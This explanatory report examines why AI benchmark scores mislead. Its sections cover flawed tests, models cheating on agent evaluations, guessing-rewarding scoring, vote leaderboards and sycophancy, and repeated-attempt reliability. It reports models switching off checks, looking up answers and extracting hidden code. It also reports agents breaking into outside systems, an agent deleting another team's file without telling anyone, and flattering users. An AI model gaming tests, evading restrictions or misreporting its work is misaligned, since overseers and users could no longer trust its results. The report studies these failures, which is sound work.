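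The repaired test also offers some evidence on whether the faults had put OpenAI's models at an unfair disadvantage. OpenAI was right that the old test was badly flawed, but on the new version GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% and GPT‑5.6 Sol 95.5%, both behind Opus 5. Nobody has published a rerun of GPT‑5.5 and Opus 4.7, the two models that had competed on the old version in April. OpenAI has also not released its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders cannot work out whether the tasks it rejected had hurt its own models most.

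### Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath

A test can have a high error rate even if its questions are private and written by experts. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's mathematics problems. Human reviewers then checked the problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June.

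Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page says that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and its changelog supports the figure:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Of the original 350 problems, 147 (42%) were corrected or removed. If the errors in all 147 had caused the grader to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the original version.

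Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar. The old version had therefore ranked the models fairly well by mathematical ability but understated how good they were. Claude Fable 5 led the corrected version with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

OpenAI's funding gave Epoch AI a conflict of interest as well. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns 300 of the questions and has the solutions to 250 of them. But Epoch AI was admitting errors in its own work, and the correction raised other companies' scores too. It also kept the old version available and published a repaired one, whereas OpenAI only advised people to stop using SWE-Bench Pro.

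Keeping FrontierMath's problems private made leaks less likely, but it also meant that few people could spot the errors. OpenAI announced o3's record on the benchmark in December 2024, and the corrections came 18 months later. SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are public, and the LessWrong audit of that benchmark appeared within a day of OpenAI's recommendation.

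## Passing a test without doing the task

A model can pass a test without doing the task, even when the questions are sound and the answer key is accurate. An agent can run code and often search the web, and it can use these tools during the test to find the answer or fool the grader. Unlike contamination, where the answers are in the model's training data, this can happen on a benchmark released after the model.

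### What counts as cheating

NIST, the US standards agency, tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for the center, defines evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it, to solve the task in a way that undermines the measurement. CAISI's *Background* explains that only the evaluator's intent counts, because the score is misleading whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better.

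Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two types. In "solution contamination", the model finds information that gives the answer away. GPT-5, for example, searched online for a walkthrough of a hacking puzzle and submitted the answer it found there. In "grader gaming", the model produces something that the grader accepts but that doesn't complete the task. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check inside a program fail. It switched off the check, which let the tests pass without fixing the bug.

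CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test records for both types:

| Benchmark | What the models did | Type | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Looked up answers and walkthroughs online | Finding the solution | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | Finding the solution | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Gaming the grader | 0.2% |
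| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version (attacks on known software flaws) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | Gaming the grader | 4.8% |

These rates are lower bounds. According to CAISI, people confirmed every case in the table, but the tool may have missed others. The rates also leave out failed attempts, which were much more common. For instance, all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded.

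Most of the rates are very low, but they are averages over several models and can hide a higher rate for one of them. On SWE-bench Verified, all five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so cheating could have raised its score by up to one percentage point. Both cases of looking up newer code came from o3, and CAISI found no successful cheating by the other three models. New records on that benchmark often beat the old one by less than a point, so a one-point gain can change which model leads.

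### How much cheating adds to a score

Later research found far more cheating on Cybench. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles, with web search tools and no instructions about cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, and 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. That is about 15% of all runs, compared with the 0.3% CAISI found.

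Some of the gap comes from differences in method. Kouremetis and colleagues tested newer models and gave them search tools. They also counted a pass as cheated if the model cheated at any point, whereas CAISI counted only passes that resulted from cheating.

Only 26.1% of the runs were passes without cheating, 15 points below the average score. That gap may overstate the effect of cheating, because a model that cheats on a puzzle may also be able to solve it honestly. When the researchers threatened to fail any model that cheated, the average rate of honest passes rose to 34.4%. By this measure, cheating had added about seven points to the average score. With no instruction about cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles, only eight of them honestly. It passed 20, all honestly, after a milder instruction not to cheat, but only 14 under the threat. Each model attempted each puzzle only once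 under each instruction, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions from differences of four puzzles or fewer.

IQuestLab announced that its open-weight programming model, IQuest-Coder-V1, had scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The test environment was out of date and gave the model access to later versions of the projects' code, including the fixes. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers. AICYBR's *IQuest-Coder-V1* reports that IQuestLab then reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

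If the model had failed every task on which it had copied, its score would have fallen by about 20 points (a quarter of 81.4%), to around 61%. It fell by only 5.2 points, which suggests that the model could solve most of those tasks without copying. However, the model may have remembered some of the fixes from training, and IQuestLab ran both tests itself.

Even this modest correction dropped the model from first place. In the comparison table in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026), the best rival is Claude Opus 4.5 with 80.9%. The original score was higher, but the corrected score of 76.2% ties for fifth. IQuest still calls the corrected score one of its "leading results" on the model's download page. Other evaluators close the loophole before they run the test. Epoch AI, for example, deletes the later history of each project and blocks internet access.

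Companies do not always check for cheating before they publish results. Kouremetis and colleagues found that none of the four developers in their study that evaluate hacking ability reported checking those results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated runs from its programming scores for Claude Opus 4.7 but did not apply the same check to its hacking results.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and METR's three estimates

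Sometimes a model cheats so much that nobody can work out a corrected score. The nonprofit METR's headline figure is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. When METR tested GPT‑5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

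METR's estimate depends heavily on how it counts such runs:

| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs long tasks that the model sometimes fails. If cheating counts as success, there are apparently too few failures to locate that point. The estimate is then far longer than the longest tasks in the test, which take a person about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If METR leaves out the runs with cheating, it has no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval in the middle row extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

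METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours for Sol. Transformer notes that this would put Sol about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But the estimate may be too low, because Sol might have been able to do some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, as other models did on Cybench.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. Those scores came from OpenAI, which also reviewed METR's post before publication.

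### Benchmarks that reward doing nothing

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have shown that many agent benchmarks can give top scores to a program that does none of the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 one such program scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the eighth. In May, Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks with an automated tool, which found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten.

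These audits show how high a model could score by cheating, but they are weak evidence about how models got their published scores. Although the tool defeated SWE-bench Verified, among other benchmarks, CAISI found successful cheating in only about 0.3% of its runs on that benchmark. But the models in CAISI's records date from 2025 or earlier, and models that are better at programming will probably find more of the gaps.

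Many of the flaws can be fixed. Wang and colleagues also used their tool to repair four benchmarks that had no fatal design faults. The share of tasks the tool could exploit fell from nearly all to under 10%, and to zero on two of the four.

### How widely models differ

The security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

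Gray Swan counts more things as cheating than CAISI does, including reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. A grader that only measured free space would have passed this run.

Gray Swan's rates show that models with similar benchmark scores may behave very differently at work. On the programming test DeepSWE in September, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored within half a point of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of Gray Swan's best performer. Gray Swan wrote the scenarios itself, so the rates do not measure how much of any model's score on a public benchmark comes from cheating.

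A model that rarely cheats on one set of tasks may still cheat on others. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks with explicit limits on what they may do. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems or searched online, while Anthropic's models got around the restrictions on their test environment.

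When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how, during an OpenAI test in July 2026, the company's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship. In an earlier experiment cited by CAISI, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that the more capable models generally cheated more. These results may be compatible, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat.

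### Whether training teaches it

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader accepts a shortcut, training reinforces it just as it would a correct solution. CAISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both described catching models taking such shortcuts on programming tasks during training.

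There is some evidence that a habit from training carries over to new tests, though this is harder to show. Kouremetis and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research and OpenAI which found that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what a grader prefers, relative to what users or developers want. They also cite an experiment in which models played chess against a stronger opponent. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, hacked the game in 88% of runs, while the chat models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers nudged them. Developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to build reasoning models, so this result is consistent with a habit carried over from training. But the two kinds of model differ in other ways too, and CAISI caught GPT-4o crashing a server to pass a task.

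AISI thinks the details of training, including training meant to make models behave well, substantially affect how much models cheat. Gray Swan's results support this view, since the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also use reinforcement learning. Training on graded tasks probably encourages cheating, but developers can evidently keep the rate low.

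### How far the instructions explain it

Some of what researchers call cheating is a reasonable reading of the task. Kouremetis and colleagues gave the models web search and, in the first condition, did not forbid looking up solutions. In that condition, 161 of the 167 runs with cheating involved a web search. An employee who looked up a known solution might well deserve praise. The score still doesn't accurately measure hacking ability, but looking up a solution when no rule forbids it is weaker evidence that the model would disobey a user than breaking a rule would be.

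Clear rules reduced attempted cheating. A plain instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately cut the share of runs with an attempt from 33.0% to 18.6%, and a threat of automatic failure with a list of forbidden actions cut it to 8.5%. METR believes that its cheating rates depend partly on the wording of the task and the instructions in the scaffold. Two companies could therefore report different scores for the same model just because one of them told it not to look up the answers.

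According to Transformer, OpenAI similarly blamed GPT‑5.6 Sol's misbehaviour on the model being too eager to finish tasks and reading instructions too permissively. Sol also misbehaved outside tests. In about one in 400 real programming tasks from OpenAI's staff, it did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

Unclear instructions can't explain all of the cheating, though. Eight of the 22 models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating after the explicit threat, and in seven cases a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. AISI's tasks also had rules, but when AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

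Seeing other agents cheat can also lead an agent to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. Most benchmarks test one agent at a time, so a company that runs agents in teams could see much more cheating than a model's test results suggest.

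## Scoring rules that reward guessing and pleasing answers

A model can also raise its score without cheating, by guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can gain a point but never lose one. If developers choose and train models by these scores, they will tend to get models that guess, and the scores won't show it. Leaderboards based on votes have a related problem, because voters favour long, confident and agreeable answers as well as correct ones.

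### Why guessing always wins

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or no answer. A model with probability p of being right then earns p points on average by answering, so answering is better than declining even when p is tiny. For example, a model that guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers at random will get about one right and 364 wrong, and on average it will score higher than a model that admits it doesn't know.

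Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring rules that reward guessing are a main reason why models still hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state plausible falsehoods. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in autumn, when his birthday falls.

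Kalai and colleagues' argument has two stages. In the first, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so to know one the model must have seen it, preferably more than once. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage.

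Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but benchmark scores discourage declining. Suppose a hypothetical Model A never hallucinates and indicates when it is unsure, while Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. B will beat A on any test with right-or-wrong grading, so a developer who picks the higher-scoring model will choose B.

The researchers examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards to see how common such grading is. Nine, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader to score answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a false answer. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, but OpenAI and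 Google have published their own models' results on several of them.

This argument shows that guessing is the best way to get a high score, but not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from scoring. Training experiments give more direct evidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy and increases wrong answers on other kinds of question. Having models state their confidence in each answer, and adding a reward for accurate confidence, improved both their accuracy and their confidence estimates. A scoring rule can therefore change how a model behaves as well as where it ranks.

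### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers and announce the deduction in the question. The test-maker picks a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average gain from answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by (1 − t) leaves p − t, so answering raises the expected score only if p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. A threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points, and a threshold of zero removes it, which gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading. India's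 JEE entrance exam uses penalties of this kind, and the American SAT once did.

Two OpenAI models change places under this rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Applying the penalties to those results gives these scores per 100 questions:

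| Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays above | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% confidence | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| 1 point | 50% | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| 3 points | 75% | −46.4 | −209.8 |

o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's. But GPT-5-mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points, so only someone who thinks wrong answers are almost harmless should prefer o4-mini. If each wrong answer loses one point or more, a program that always declined to answer would beat both models.

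The models were not told of any penalty when they produced those answers. When Kalai and colleagues told them that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped declining questions and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its earlier score was lower because it had declined more questions, and apparently not because it had less knowledge. Declining was also sensible, since fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right. They added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones.

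The researchers then tested a simple way to reduce hallucination in four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, compared its two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. Judging by the published scores, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%. But it also cut that model's accuracy from 71% to 61%, and lowered the accuracy of the other three. A developer that advertised accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out.

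With a stated penalty of one point, the check raised all four scores, so the same developer would have a reason to include it. But stating the penalty did not by itself stop the models from answering questions they should have declined. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points.

### Leaderboards that penalise errors

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis has published a ranking that penalizes wrong answers. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions about business, health, law, software and other fields. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the prompt, which states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Each wrong answer therefore loses one point, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50%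 likely to be right. The prompt doesn't state the penalty or this threshold.

Claude Fable 5.2 led in December 2026 with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Each wrong answer subtracts one point, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It declined or got partly right about 9%, so when it did not have the full answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time. It leads because it answers so many questions correctly, and a one-point penalty is too small to cancel that advantage.

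Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, was third with 8%, and an even smaller one, MiniCPM5-1B, had led in June with 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so a buyer needs to read the rate together with the model's accuracy.

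Models have improved quickly on this test. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April 2026, at 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise in accuracy from 57% to 79% probably understates the progress.

A penalty for hallucinations can reveal weaknesses that other rankings miss. When the test came out, The Decoder noted that MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's general index but poorly on this test because they hallucinated so much. Artificial Analysis has since applied a stricter rule to legal work. In its version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, a document that meets every requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This discourages invention in otherwise good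 work, but it doesn't discourage bluffing when a document would probably fail anyway, because the lowest possible score is zero.

### Objections to penalties

Kalai and colleagues admit that any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and a benchmark's designers can't know which kind of mistake its readers care about. The choice of threshold can change which model ranks first. If AA-Omniscience deducted three points for a wrong answer instead of one, Fable 5.2's current answers would score about 43. Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake it if Gemini got at least half the questions right. The researchers propose testing models at several stated thresholds so that readers can choose the one closest to their own work.

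Penalties might also teach models to decline too often, and a lawyer gains little from an assistant that avoids mistakes by not answering. The GPT-5-mini experiment suggests checking for this by asking the model the same questions again, telling it to guess, and counting how many of the new answers are right. If most are, the model was too cautious. A harder problem is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and keep bluffing when it doesn't, and a test that always announces the penalty would miss this.

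It is also unclear whether many people will look at the penalised scores. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers often use plain accuracy as the headline SimpleQA score, although the benchmark's creators did not intend that. They cite Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as an example. They therefore want penalties in the main benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, not only in separate hallucination tests that a developer can leave out of its launch table.

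### What wins votes

Human voters also penalise doubt. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits were associated with winning on Chatbot Arena. Structured formatting (0.17) and wordiness (0.16) had the strongest positive associations, ahead of factual correctness (0.11) and confident statements (0.10). Conciseness (−0.09) and admitting limitations or uncertainty (−0.05) were associated with losing. A model can therefore gain votes by sounding sure as well as by being correct. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

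Length is the easiest of these traits to measure. On a small voting site described in *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. This doesn't prove that voters reward padding, because a longer answer may also be more complete.

The effects of individual features are usually modest. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent's *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Chatbot Arena. After accounting for the models and other features, one standard deviation more bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, that would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. A more varied vocabulary had a slightly larger effect. These small advantages can still matter in a ranking, because a model that always uses bold text has the advantage in nearly every contest.

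### How style control works

LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjustment called style control in August 2024. The site's ordinary ratings predict each contest from the gap between the two models' strengths. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the adjustment adds the differences in length, headings, bold text and lists between the two answers:

chance that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B + effect of style differences)

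Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The calculation estimates the strengths and the style effects together from all the votes. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model writes them, it attributes part of a wordy model's success to length and lowers that model's estimated strength. LMSYS measured each difference in proportion to the total, so the difference between 40 and 20 words counts for much more than the difference between 520 and 500.

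Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Other voting sites make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a correction that also accounts for how long each answer took to load.

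Style control cannot separate useful length from padding, so a model that writes longer answers because it explains things better loses credit it earned. LMSYS acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. The adjustment can also leave much of the link between length and rating in place. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating fell from 0.78 to 0.72 after style control, though these figures are imprecise because they cover only ten models.

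The French study is the best test of whether adjusted rankings are better. Its full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. But when Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that the adjusted one measured capability better, and they recommend publishing the two side by side. A model that ranks high on both is a safer choice than one that leads only before the adjustment, but neither ranking measures how often a model's answers are true.

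The original version of style control also did not adjust for tone. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* used an AI model to classify the tone of answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for tone and emojis as well as style lowered Grok-3 and Meta's chatty experimental Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the drier Claude 3.7. Emojis had almost no effect of their own once the calculation included tone.

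Agreeing with the user can win votes too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, defines sycophancy as agreeing when the user needs correction. In its Chatbot Arena sample, the winning answer was the more agreeable one 28.4% of the time and the less agreeable one 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 points. Much of that agreement was harmless, since users are often right. But the gap grew to 23.4 points when the user had made an unsound moral claim, for instance about a dispute with another person. On a different dataset, whose makers recruited people from five countries to capture diverse values, the less agreeable answer to such claims won more often, by 2.3 points. How much voters reward flattery evidently depends on who they are and what the site asks of them.

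Replacing the voters with AI judges would not solve the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that AI judges favoured vague and sycophantic answers more strongly than people did.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

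The update had passed the tests OpenAI relied on most. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the automated evaluations generally looked good. People also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they had no score to support this, and none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI followed the test results over the testers' concerns and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

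OpenAI's early explanation was a combination of several changes, including a new training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish a test of each change on its own, so the buttons' contribution is unknown.

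The A/B test probably failed because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Both recorded whether people liked an answer soon after reading it, so they couldn't show whether the advice had served those people well a month later. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the user metrics look good.

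Later research found that the problem did not end with that update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that chatbots leaned towards the user's stated position on average across 30 decision tasks. Another AI model rated the conversations and counted any agreement, even with users who were right, so this is only moderate evidence of sycophancy in the stricter sense.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues investigated what causes the stricter kind. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. Putting a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models.

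In 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. The newer result makes a broad effect more likely, though the profiles and questions were artificial. Benchmark questions usually include no information about the user, so a model could pass a sycophancy test and still flatter people whose details are stored in its memory.

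## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A legitimate correct answer shows only that a system succeeded on that attempt. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. To find out how often this happens, evaluators have to run every task several times and count the successes for each task separately.

### Three ways to count repeated attempts

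Suppose a system has a probability p of solving a particular task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Evaluators use three measures, each averaged over all the tasks in the benchmark:

- pass@1 = average of p
- pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = average of p^k

Pass@k is the share of tasks a system solves at least once in k attempts, while pass^k is the share it solves every time. If a system has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so its chance of solving the task at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

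Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. They then calculate the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, would include at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimate for each task is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) for pass@k and C(c, k)/C(n, k) for pass^k. When k equals n, the pass^k estimate averaged across tasks is the share of tasks with no failures.

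Two agents with the same average can differ enormously on the other two measures:

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | over 99.99% | about 17% |
| Always solves the same 80% of tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Pass^8 measures success over repeated attempts at the same task. If each agent were given eight different tasks drawn at random, both would complete all eight only about 17% of the time. The consistent agent's advantage is that its failures are predictable, like those of the system that misread only handwritten forms.

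### How small errors add up

Long tasks have a similar problem within a single attempt. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To complete the task 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

These assumptions are often too pessimistic. An agent that runs a faulty command can read the error message and try another. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, its rate of fatal errors falls to 0.1% per step and its chance of finishing rises to about 90%. Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. If the agent made errors on 10% of steps in a tenth of its tasks and none in the rest, its average would still be 1%, but it would fail nearly all of the tasks in the first group and finish all the others. Models that complete programming tasks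 lasting many hours must make very few errors or repair most of those they make.

### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a set of 507 simulated office tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and internal support for a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a customer or employee played by another AI model, looks up records and company policy, and changes the company's database. The grader compares the final database with the expected one and fails the attempt if a change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. In 30 tasks, it also checks the agent's reply.

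In one task, a recently promoted bank employee asks for write access to an internal program. The agent confirms his new role and finds that he has read-only access. It then tries to grant access as if he had none, gets an error because he already has access, and doesn't recover. The bank's policy is to handle a change of access level as a new request.

Each model attempted every task 20 times, starting from a fresh copy of the database. These are the results for five of them:

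| Model | pass@1 | Solved at least once | Published pass^20 | Solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 tasks (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 tasks (25.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 tasks (16.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 tasks (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 tasks (13.4%) |

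Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but Astra got the same result on all 20 attempts for 378 tasks, compared with 99 for Kimi-K3. Astra ranks fifth on pass@1 and second on pass^20, where it is nearly tied with Opus 5. A company that could test Astra on its own work would soon learn which tasks to give it. Kimi-K3 can do more of the tasks, but somebody would have to check nearly all of its work.

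The last two columns differ because the published pass^20 is mostly an estimate, not a plain count of tasks solved in all 20 attempts. Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task solved 19 times out of 20 still counts as about 0.36 of a success. They preferred this method because it separates models better on hard tasks, but it makes Kimi-K3 look more consistent than it was. Opus 5's published figure exactly matches its plain count, so the researchers probably calculated it differently. The plain counts are safer for comparing the models.

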